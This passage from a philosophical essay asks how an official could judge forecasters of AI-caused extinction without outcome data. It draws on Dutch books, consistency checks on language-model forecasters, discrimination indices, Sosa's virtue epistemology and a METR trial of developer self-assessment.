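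We can reverse this situation without changing the numbers in the example of the 100 researchers. Perhaps the 40 who said yes read a persuasive but mistaken essay, and the 60 who said no have never heard of it and so underestimate how many people it convinced. Everyone who said yes still gets a bonus of 0.42. The official can't tell from the scores why the answer was surprising, and she would need to know that to judge whether it is the informed one.

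### Probabilities that fit together

Some errors in a set of probabilities can be detected without knowing any outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 50% chance that AI will have automated most research work by 2035. If it has, she says, there is a 10% chance that an AI-assisted attack will have shut down a national power grid by then. She gives a 2% chance that both will happen. The first two figures imply a 5% chance of both (50% × 10%), so the three can't all be right.

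If she is willing to bet at her own odds, someone can take advantage of this. She sells a ticket for $2 that pays $100 if both events happen. She buys a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if both happen and refunds her $10 if research is not automated. She also buys a ticket for $5 that pays $10 if research is automated. The table gives her gain or loss on each bet.

| What happens | Ticket she sold | Ticket with refund | Ticket on research | Total |
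|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and attack | −$98 | +$90 | +$5 | −$3 |
| Automation, no attack | +$2 | −$10 | +$5 | −$3 |
| No automation | +$2 | $0 | −$5 | −$3 |

She loses $3 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It shows that at least one of her figures is wrong, but not which one. She could remove the loss by raising the 2% to 5%, lowering the 10% to 4%, or lowering the 50% to 20%.

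*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure. An AI system gives probabilities for logically related questions, and its inconsistency is measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. The bets use logarithmic scoring, so small errors matter more when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. If the system gives 50% to an event and 51% to its not happening, the guaranteed profit is about 0.0001. If it gives 3% and 98%, which also add up to 101%, the profit is about 0.001, ten times as large. This suits forecasts of extinction, where moving from 2% to 3% raises the estimated risk by half.

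They tested language models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on ten kinds of check. They compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. In the table, a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. For comparison, the last row replaces inconsistency with the models' error rate on a set of college exam questions.

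| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability (as in the betting example) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on college exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

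The results for conditional probabilities are impressive, probably because these checks are hard to pass without thinking about how events are connected. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the checks for negation and rewording but fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%. But the ten checks together did only a little better than exam scores, which suggests that they partly measured each model's general capability. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they tested few forecasters.

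They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the guaranteed profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably more accurate, nor more consistent on other checks. By contrast, a small language model trained to answer forecasting questions accurately also became much more consistent about long-term events. Consistency seems to be partly a by-product of forecasting skill, but people can also produce it without that skill.

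This makes coherence a poor way to choose between the hypothetical forecaster and her rival. Her 3% chance of extinction follows from her 40% chance of an attack on a power grid and her estimates of extinction with and without one, and his 0.38% follows from his own figures in the same way. Nobody could guarantee a profit by betting against either of them, yet the evidence can't support both estimates. Someone who began with 90% and adjusted everything else to fit would also be coherent.

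### Telling cases apart

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure of expertise that needs neither outcomes nor other judges. They reasoned that an expert should notice differences between cases that a novice would miss, and should judge the same case the same way when she sees it again. Their measure, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, divides her discrimination between different cases by her inconsistency on repeated ones. It builds on a ratio that the statistician William Cochran suggested in 1943.

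There is only one future to forecast, so the official would have to use imaginary cases, say three scenarios. In the first, governments test AI systems strictly and developers understand how the systems work. In the second, only the tests are in place, and in the third, neither condition holds. Three judges estimate the risk of catastrophe in each scenario, and again a month later. One simple version of the index divides the variance of a judge's average answers to the three scenarios by the average variance of the judge's repeated answers to the same scenario.

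| Judge | First scenario | Second scenario | Third scenario | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 2%, 4% | 10%, 12% | 30%, 32% | 104 |
| Emil | 2%, 20% | 25%, 5% | 18%, 36% | 0.4 |
| Fay | 30%, 32% | 10%, 12% | 2%, 4% | 104 |

Emil's answers to the same scenario vary more than his average answers to different scenarios, so his estimates contain little information about the scenarios. A judge who said 3% every time would show no discrimination between scenarios. The index improves on calibration here, because someone like Ana, who gave the same chance of rain every day, can be perfectly calibrated. The index can reveal both inconsistency and a lack of discrimination, which a single published estimate would hide.

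It can't distinguish Dora from Fay. Fay thinks the scenario with strict tests and good understanding is the most dangerous, and the one with neither is the safest. She is as consistent as Dora and distinguishes the scenarios just as sharply, but in the opposite direction. Her answers look perverse because most people have a view about which scenario is safer. If the scenarios differed in a way whose effect nobody understood, such as whether one advanced system existed or many, we would not know whether to believe Dora or Fay.

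Consistency helped Goldberg's formulas for diagnosing patients because the clinicians they were modeled on were already using roughly the right information. The astrologer is consistent but uses the wrong information. She calculates a horoscope from the date and place of birth, gives different people different readings, and gives the same person the same reading a month later, so her index would be extremely high.

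The test is also harder to run on people than it looks. Dora may remember that she said 10% last month and repeat it to look consistent. She might also learn something during the month that justifies a different answer, in which case changing her answer would be to her credit. The official could reduce both problems by hiding the repeated scenarios among many others and asking about all of them within a few days.

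### Recognition by other experts

In practice, officials mostly choose experts by reputation. Even the 2022 tournament had to rely on something similar. Analysts categorized applicants by their publications and work history, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Editors, reviewers and employers had therefore already decided who had these credentials.

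Recognition is good evidence of competence when the people who give it can check what they are recognizing. Chess players know who the strongest players are because they have lost to them. Even an outsider can judge a car mechanic by whether the car starts. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only an expert can evaluate other experts. This happens when outsiders have no test of expertise in the field and the field isn't connected to another field that has one.

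Nguyen thinks some philosophers are too pessimistic in concluding that a beginner on a cognitive island can never find an expert, since people have some ability of their own to begin with. But he describes a trap he calls a runaway echo chamber. Even a sincere and diligent person can fall into it if she starts with slightly mistaken views. She chooses advisers who seem sensible to her, their advice strengthens her mistakes, and she then uses those mistaken views to choose her next advisers.

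The extinction question meets Nguyen's first condition, because no outsider can test a person's reliability about it. It is less clear whether it meets the second. Part of the forecaster's argument concerns chips, software and government, and people can check her on these subjects. If chip engineers say that she understands chips, the official has good evidence that she does. But the official has to rely on the people who already study the extinction question, and who choose one another, to assess how well she combines these parts and judges the behaviour of agents more capable than people.

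When people honour only those who agree with them, the size of each camp affects who is honoured most. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 60 think AI will probably not cause a catastrophe and 40 think it will. Each votes for the person she considers the best judge of the question, and nobody votes for herself or for anyone in the other camp. The leading optimist could receive up to 59 votes, and the leading pessimist no more than 39. An official who followed the vote would choose the optimist even if the pessimists were right. If she had held the vote at a conference that mainly attracts people worried about AI, she would have chosen a pessimist.

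This concern applies to the tournament. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted a finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Attending a meetup doesn't make anyone a worse judge, and people may go because they have thought hard about the risks, but it makes the experts' agreement less independent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, didn't materially change either side's views. We would have expected more change if either group had recognized superior competence in the other.

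### Failing a test and passing it

Failing some of these tests shows that a forecaster has made an error. If his probabilities permit a sure loss, at least one of them differs from what the evidence supports. If Emil says 2% and then 20% about the same scenario without learning anything new, at least one answer was wrong. These errors count against his judgment of AI as directly as against his judgment of anything else. Bad peer prediction is much weaker evidence, because it may only show that a person doesn't know her colleagues. Lack of recognition is also weak evidence if the recognized experts choose people who agree with them.

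Passing a consistency test is less informative than failing one. Suppose a good test would be passed by 95% of people who are competent to judge extinction and 80% of careful people who are not. If the official starts with 20% confidence that the forecaster is competent, a pass raises it to about 23%, while a failure lowers it to about 6%. Passing several tests would add little more, because the same general carefulness helps with all of them.

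The official can still use these tests to shorten a list of candidates by excluding people who can't keep their probabilities consistent or who give the same estimate whatever the scenario. The astrologer would pass both tests, but the official can dismiss her anyway, because astrologers' predictions about ordinary life have failed and nothing we know about planets suggests that they should succeed. Both reasons come from outside the tests, and to judge a forecaster of extinction the official would again need outside evidence. She would need the forecaster's record on questions that people can check and a theory that connects those questions to extinction.

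Disagreement is an exception, because it is direct evidence about reliability in this domain, even without outcomes. Suppose the official finds a group of judges who are consistent, discriminating and well regarded, and asks them many yes-or-no questions about the long-run effects of AI. If they divide 60 to 40 on every question, the average member can't be right more than 60% of the time, even if the majority is always correct. So consistency, discrimination and a good reputation, even together, don't guarantee high reliability on such questions. The limit applies only to the average, so a few members might be right every time, but the official can't tell which ones from the disagreement alone.

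## Knowing when one is competent to judge

The forecaster has to assess her own competence, as the official does. Before she says 3%, she can consider whether she is good enough at questions like this one to answer at all. Sosa thinks this takes a second-order competence, which a person can lack even if she is very good at answering the questions themselves.

### Diana's choice of shots

An archer in a competition has to shoot when her turn comes, even if she is tired or the light is bad. Diana, the huntress in Sosa's best-known example, chooses her own shots, so we can criticize her choices separately from her archery. Sosa told Marshall that a shot at distant prey in poor light and strong wind may be badly chosen even if Diana shoots superbly and hits. If she has one arrow left and better targets are probably nearby, she should pass up a shot she could reasonably take with a full quiver.

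A shot is apt if it hits because of the archer's competence. It is fully apt if a competent assessment of the risk also guided her to take it. Carter's *De Minimis Normativism* explains how a shot can be apt without being fully apt. In one of Sosa's cases, a huntress who has drunk a lot of wine shoots at a rabbit in twilight fog, thinking she has little chance. She hits it, and she was in fact reliable enough even in that state. Her shot was apt but not fully apt, because she had misjudged her own ability. In a case of Carter's, the basketball player Stephen Curry correctly judges that he is not yet too tired to shoot reliably, but then flips a coin to decide whether to shoot. He shoots and scores. His shot is apt, but it is not fully apt because he acted on the coin flip instead of his assessment.

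Sosa distinguishes grades of knowledge in the same way. The table illustrates them with a doctor who correctly says that a scan shows a tumour.

| Grade | What it requires | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Animal knowledge | A belief that is true because of competence | She recognizes the tumour through her skill at reading scans |
| Reflective knowledge | An apt awareness that the belief is apt | She also knows that she is reliable with scans like this |
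| Knowing full well | That awareness guides her to the belief | She would have passed the scan to a colleague if she had doubted her reliability |
| Secure knowledge full well | Her competences are also safely in place | She could not easily have been working with a faulty scanner |

Sosa added the last grade recently, and it changes what he says about people who could easily have been badly placed. In 2016 he told Marshall that the driver who sees the one real barn among façades does not know full well that it is a barn, because she cannot competently take her good situation for granted. Greco describes Sosa's example of Simone, a pilot who often trains in a simulator and always believes that she is in a real plane. By 2021 Sosa held that when she really is flying, she can know full well what is happening, although her knowledge is not secure. A forecaster could likewise know something full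 well about AI even if she might easily have had misleading evidence, but she would still need the competence to assess her own chances.

### Guessing, judging and declining to answer

Sosa's quiz contestant only guesses, whereas his oncologist judges, which means that she tries to be right through competence. The contestant has no reason to keep quiet when he has no idea, since a lucky answer still wins the prize. The oncologist has a reason to keep quiet in that situation, because her patient will assume that she answers only when she is competent to.

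In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) saw a problem here for his theory. Someone who suspends judgment is not trying to reach the truth, yet we seem to assess suspending by the same standards as believing. He answers that both serve a wider aim, to judge if and only if one would judge aptly. Diana has the same kind of aim when she decides whether to shoot, and we can criticize her for lowering her bow as well as for raising it. A person can therefore fail by answering when she would not be reliable enough, or by declining when she would be. Sosa finds the idea in Descartes, who thought that someone who affirms what he does not clearly perceive is at fault even if he happens to be right.

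According to Sosa, standards of acceptable risk vary by domain. Doodling and drifting in a canoe on a calm lake have almost none. In competition archery, participants have little or no choice about which shots to take, so such standards have little to regulate. In surgery, and to a lesser extent in tennis and basketball, choosing badly what to attempt counts against the performance itself.

Forecasts of extinction occur in all three settings. Someone may offer a figure over dinner, a tournament may require one for every question, and a government may ask an adviser for one before it writes a law. The figure could be 3% in each case. An oncologist's willingness to give a diagnosis is some evidence that she considers herself competent. When a tournament requires a forecaster to state a number, her answer carries no such evidence. Her number could be the same whether she is doing what the oncologist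 does or guessing like the contestant.

A probability expresses a forecaster's uncertainty about whether extinction will happen, so a defender of the tournament could reply that she doesn't need the option of passing. But she may also be unsure whether the evidence supports 3% or 0.3%, and a forecast of 3% doesn't show that. A forecast of 50% could come from a meteorologist who finds the signs evenly balanced or from a tourist who has never seen a weather map.

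The organizers could solve part of this problem by asking people to mark the answers they would rather not have given. Suppose the forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions about benchmarks, marking 60 answers as judgments and 40 as guesses. She gets 54 of the judgments right (90%) and 22 of the guesses (55%). A rival also gets 76 right overall, but his judgments are right 77% of the time and his guesses 75%. They have the same first-order record, but only she can tell which of her answers to trust. An official would do better to consult her, if she is allowed to decline questions.

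*Aiming at Aptness* (2019) raises the concern that aiming to be right through one's own competence is too self-directed, and closer to a vice than to a virtue. A forecaster who cared mainly about deserving credit for being right would have odd priorities. But an adviser can have a better motive for checking her competence, since other people will act on what she says. Greco instead questions whether ordinary human knowledge typically involves this aim at all. Most people who see a cup on a table probably have no aim concerning their own eyesight. Here it is enough that advisers should have the aim, even if most knowers don't.

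### What a forecaster may take for granted

Diana could never shoot if she first had to rule out everything that might spoil her shot. Sosa therefore introduced the notion of a default assumption in *Reflection and Security* (2019). *Skepticism and Default Assumptions* (Sosa, 2021) defines it as an assumption that people can make in some domain without being negligent or reckless. A fielder has to consider how tired she is and how far away the ball will land, but she may assume that the floodlights will stay on unless something suggests otherwise. The lights staying on is a background condition, meaning something that must hold for her seat, shape and situation to be good. She doesn't need to know that it holds, and it may be quite fragile.

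Greco doubts that this adds much to earlier virtue epistemology. He distinguishes allowing people to take background conditions for granted from requiring them to assume that the conditions hold. Only the requirement is new, since virtue epistemologists never said that a person must know that her surroundings are normal before she can know anything else. Sosa uses default assumptions to answer sceptics who say that we know nothing because we might so easily be deceived, but Greco points out that allowing people to take the conditions for granted already answers them. His criticism seems right about the fielder. We give her credit for the catch because the lights were on and she was skilful, and it is hard to see what an assumption about the lights would add.

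Carter has a different worry, about which conditions count as background. Suppose Curry is practising at midnight while a beaver gnaws through a pole that supports the arena's power lines. The beaver happens to bite on the side that leaves the lights on, and Curry scores. Sosa's view implies that the shot is fully apt even though Curry knew nothing about the danger. On the same view, the shot would not have been fully apt if Curry had instead been close to exhaustion without noticing. Carter agrees with both verdicts but thinks Sosa's definition doesn't explain them. Normal air pressure is a background condition, since nobody can be in good shape without it. But a drop in pressure can also stiffen a player's joints, so it resembles tiredness, which he is supposed to monitor. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether he may ignore such a drop.

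The same difficulty arises when the forecaster assumes that ordinary trends will continue. This seems a reasonable default for a benchmark question about next year. Few people would call her negligent for failing to consider a war that stops chip production if nothing suggests that one is coming. When the question is about extinction, she might try to defend the assumption with Sosa's definition. Her evidence consists largely of past trends, so it is a good guide to the future only if those trends continue. On this argument, the trends must continue for her situation to be good, so their continuing is a background condition that she needn't check.

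This argument proves too much, because it would let anyone assume whatever her method needs. An astrologer could use it to assume that the planets influence people's lives. A better test is Sosa's proviso that there be no indication to the contrary. One of the main disagreements among people who study extinction is whether trends will continue once AI systems can do most research, and some of them have given reasons for expecting a break. The forecaster may decide that those reasons are bad, but she needs to be competent to make that judgment.

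Time also matters. Suppose she is right 90% of the time while trends continue and 50% of the time after they break, and that trends have a 5% chance of breaking each year. The table shows how often she would be right if she always assumed that trends continue.

| Forecast for | Chance that no trend has broken | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 95% | 88% |
| 2035 (nine years ahead) | 63% | 75% |
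| 2100 (74 years ahead) | 2% | 51% |

The assumption reduces her reliability very little over one year, but by 2100 she has lost nearly all of it. The official would then have no use for her answer, even if nobody could fairly accuse her of negligence. Someone who is permitted to assume something can't be blamed for assuming it, but the permission doesn't make the assumption any more likely to be true.

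### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

Hilary Kornblith denies that reflective knowledge is a better or even a separate kind of knowledge. Smithies's *Reflection On* describes Kornblith's book *On Reflection* (2012) as an attack on philosophers' habit of exaggerating the importance of reflection. Kornblith compares reflective knowledge to "consultative knowledge", his name for what a person knows after asking a range of friends. We don't usually think that asking friends produces a new kind of knowledge, though it may be a good idea. Kornblith also argues that the point of examining our beliefs is to make them more reliable, and that examining them doesn't do this. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people are bad at detecting by introspection whether an irrelevant number they have just seen has influenced an estimate.

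Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, accepts the evidence about introspection but denies that it settles the matter. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still keep her car more reliable by noticing when it sounds odd and taking it to a mechanic. Similarly, someone who reads two newspapers can notice that one is often wrong, and believe the other when they conflict, without knowing how her brain works. Perrine argues that reflection, as Sosa understands it, requires only this rough knowledge of where beliefs come from, such as knowing that eyesight is worse in the rain. He adds that assessing one's sources is a general skill that applies to perception, memory and testimony. In a theory that treats knowledge as skilled performance, this is a reason to count reflective knowledge as a separate kind.

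Perrine's reply is convincing about newspapers, but it depends on people having some way to learn which sources are good. The reader learned that one newspaper is often wrong by finding out what really happened, and drivers learned that rain impairs their sight by misreading signs in it. The forecaster has no similar feedback about extinction. She can still notice that she is tired or that she got a premise from someone unreliable, and correct for it. But if the source she needs to assess is her own reasoning about agents more capable than people, Kornblith's pessimism seems about right, at least until someone finds another way to check that reasoning.

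The official cares less about whether reflective knowledge is a separate kind of knowledge than about whether reflection changes what the forecaster says. Reflection makes the forecaster's advice more accurate if it leads her to decline questions she would have got wrong, but not if she gives the same answers she would have given anyway.

### Evidence about one's own competence

Grimm (2014), in *The Value of Reflection*, points out that people can often resolve a doubt without considering their own reliability. If someone believes that her bank is open on Saturday and then hears that local banks have been cutting their hours, she can phone the bank. Similarly, the forecaster can look up the latest scores on a benchmark. She cannot check a forecast about extinction this way. Once she has gone through the available evidence and arguments, her remaining doubt is mostly about whether she is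 good at weighing them.

Sosa says that a person who asks herself whether she knows something, and can only answer "who knows?", falls short of reflective knowledge. But a confident "yes" needs support too. If the forecaster's answer requires a competent assessment of her ability, that assessment seems to require another, without end. Sosa replied in *Judgment and Agency* that this regress is harmless. As Buhr and colleagues quote him, each further level adds less than the one before, and people soon reach the limits of what they can do. They are not at fault for stopping there. Grimm objects that a being without such limits would apparently have to reflect forever, which is an odd requirement.

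Buhr and colleagues would prefer to stop the regress by including in second-order competence the ability to check whether one's beliefs are coherent. This would give the forecaster a reason for confidence that she can inspect herself. But she could not tell from coherence alone whether her confidence is justified, since her rival's views are as coherent as hers.

Another of Sosa's defences extends the point about testing eyesight with eyes. He told Marshall that some circularity is harmless, because we have to rely on our most basic abilities to assess anything at all. But forecasting extinction is not basic in this sense, because people could investigate the world without it. The forecaster therefore can't claim she has no choice but to trust her ability to do it.

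For extinction, the problem arises at the first step of the regress, long before the higher levels. Buhr and colleagues observe that a person who judges her own skill has to draw on memories of her past performance. Diana knows which shots she can make because she has taken many and seen where the arrows went. The forecaster whose marked judgments were right 90% of the time has learned something similar about benchmarks, but she has no memories of being right or wrong about extinction, and so no evidence of this kind. Her success at marking benchmark answers would help only if the feeling by which she recognizes a guess about a benchmark also works for extinction, which is again a question about extending a partial track record.

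### A trial of self-assessment

Experienced people can misjudge their own performance even at work they do every day. METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on large software projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

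These people could program, but they were wrong about how a new tool affected them, and finishing the tasks did little to correct them. They had plenty of feedback, since they knew whether the code worked and roughly when they had finished. But they never saw how long the same task would take both with and without the tool. METR could estimate the difference only by assigning the tool at random and comparing average times.

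The result describes early 2025 tools and one small group of developers, and METR's later findings suggest the opposite effect. In February 2026, METR reported that developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought these estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

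If the 18% is correct, a returning developer who still believed in a 20% saving would now be almost right, much as someone can get the right time from a stopped clock. This wouldn't show that he had become better at assessing himself, since the tools could have improved while his belief stayed the same.

The trial shows that sincerity, experience and quick feedback of the wrong kind are not enough to make self-assessment accurate, though it doesn't show that the forecaster is wrong about her own competence.

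### Acting without a judgment

An official may find all this irrelevant. She has to decide this year whether to require precautions, and doing nothing could be the worst choice. If everyone who lacks proven competence declines to answer, she will have to decide without advice.

The official is right that she can't wait. Sosa thinks that practical concerns can bear on which questions to investigate and when to stop, but not, as Greco explains, on whether a belief amounts to knowledge. Urgency therefore can't make the forecaster more competent, but it can give the official a good reason to act on a credence while withholding judgment about whether it is the right one. Similarly, Sosa's swimmer has to choose a direction without any idea where land is, and he can swim hard towards the horizon without believing that the shore is there.

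Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution would mean a loss of one unit but cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that the official counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 units. If the true risk is 3%, the precaution is worth three units and she should adopt it. If the risk is 0.38%, it is worth only 0.38 units and she should not. She doesn't have to decide which forecaster is right. If one of them is, she should adopt the precaution as long as she gives the higher figure a probability of at least 24%. If she considers the two figures equally likely, she will act as though the risk were their average, about 1.7%, which neither forecaster believes.

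The 24% also needs support, though not necessarily as much as the 3% did, and the official may be partly guessing there too. She may also be wrong to assume that one of the two figures is correct. But it is often easier to judge that a probability is above some threshold than to say exactly what it is, and she can look for precautions that would be worthwhile across a wide range of figures. Some decisions will still depend on differences that nobody is competent to judge, and then she has to choose anyway, as the competition archer has to shoot.

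She should be careful about how she records such a choice. If she records 1.7% as a working figure, her successors will know the question is still open. They will have reason to prefer precautions they can later tighten or drop, and to fund research that might show which forecast the evidence supports. If she records it as the government's judgment of the risk, they may trust it as they would an oncologist's answer, when it was closer to a contestant's guess.
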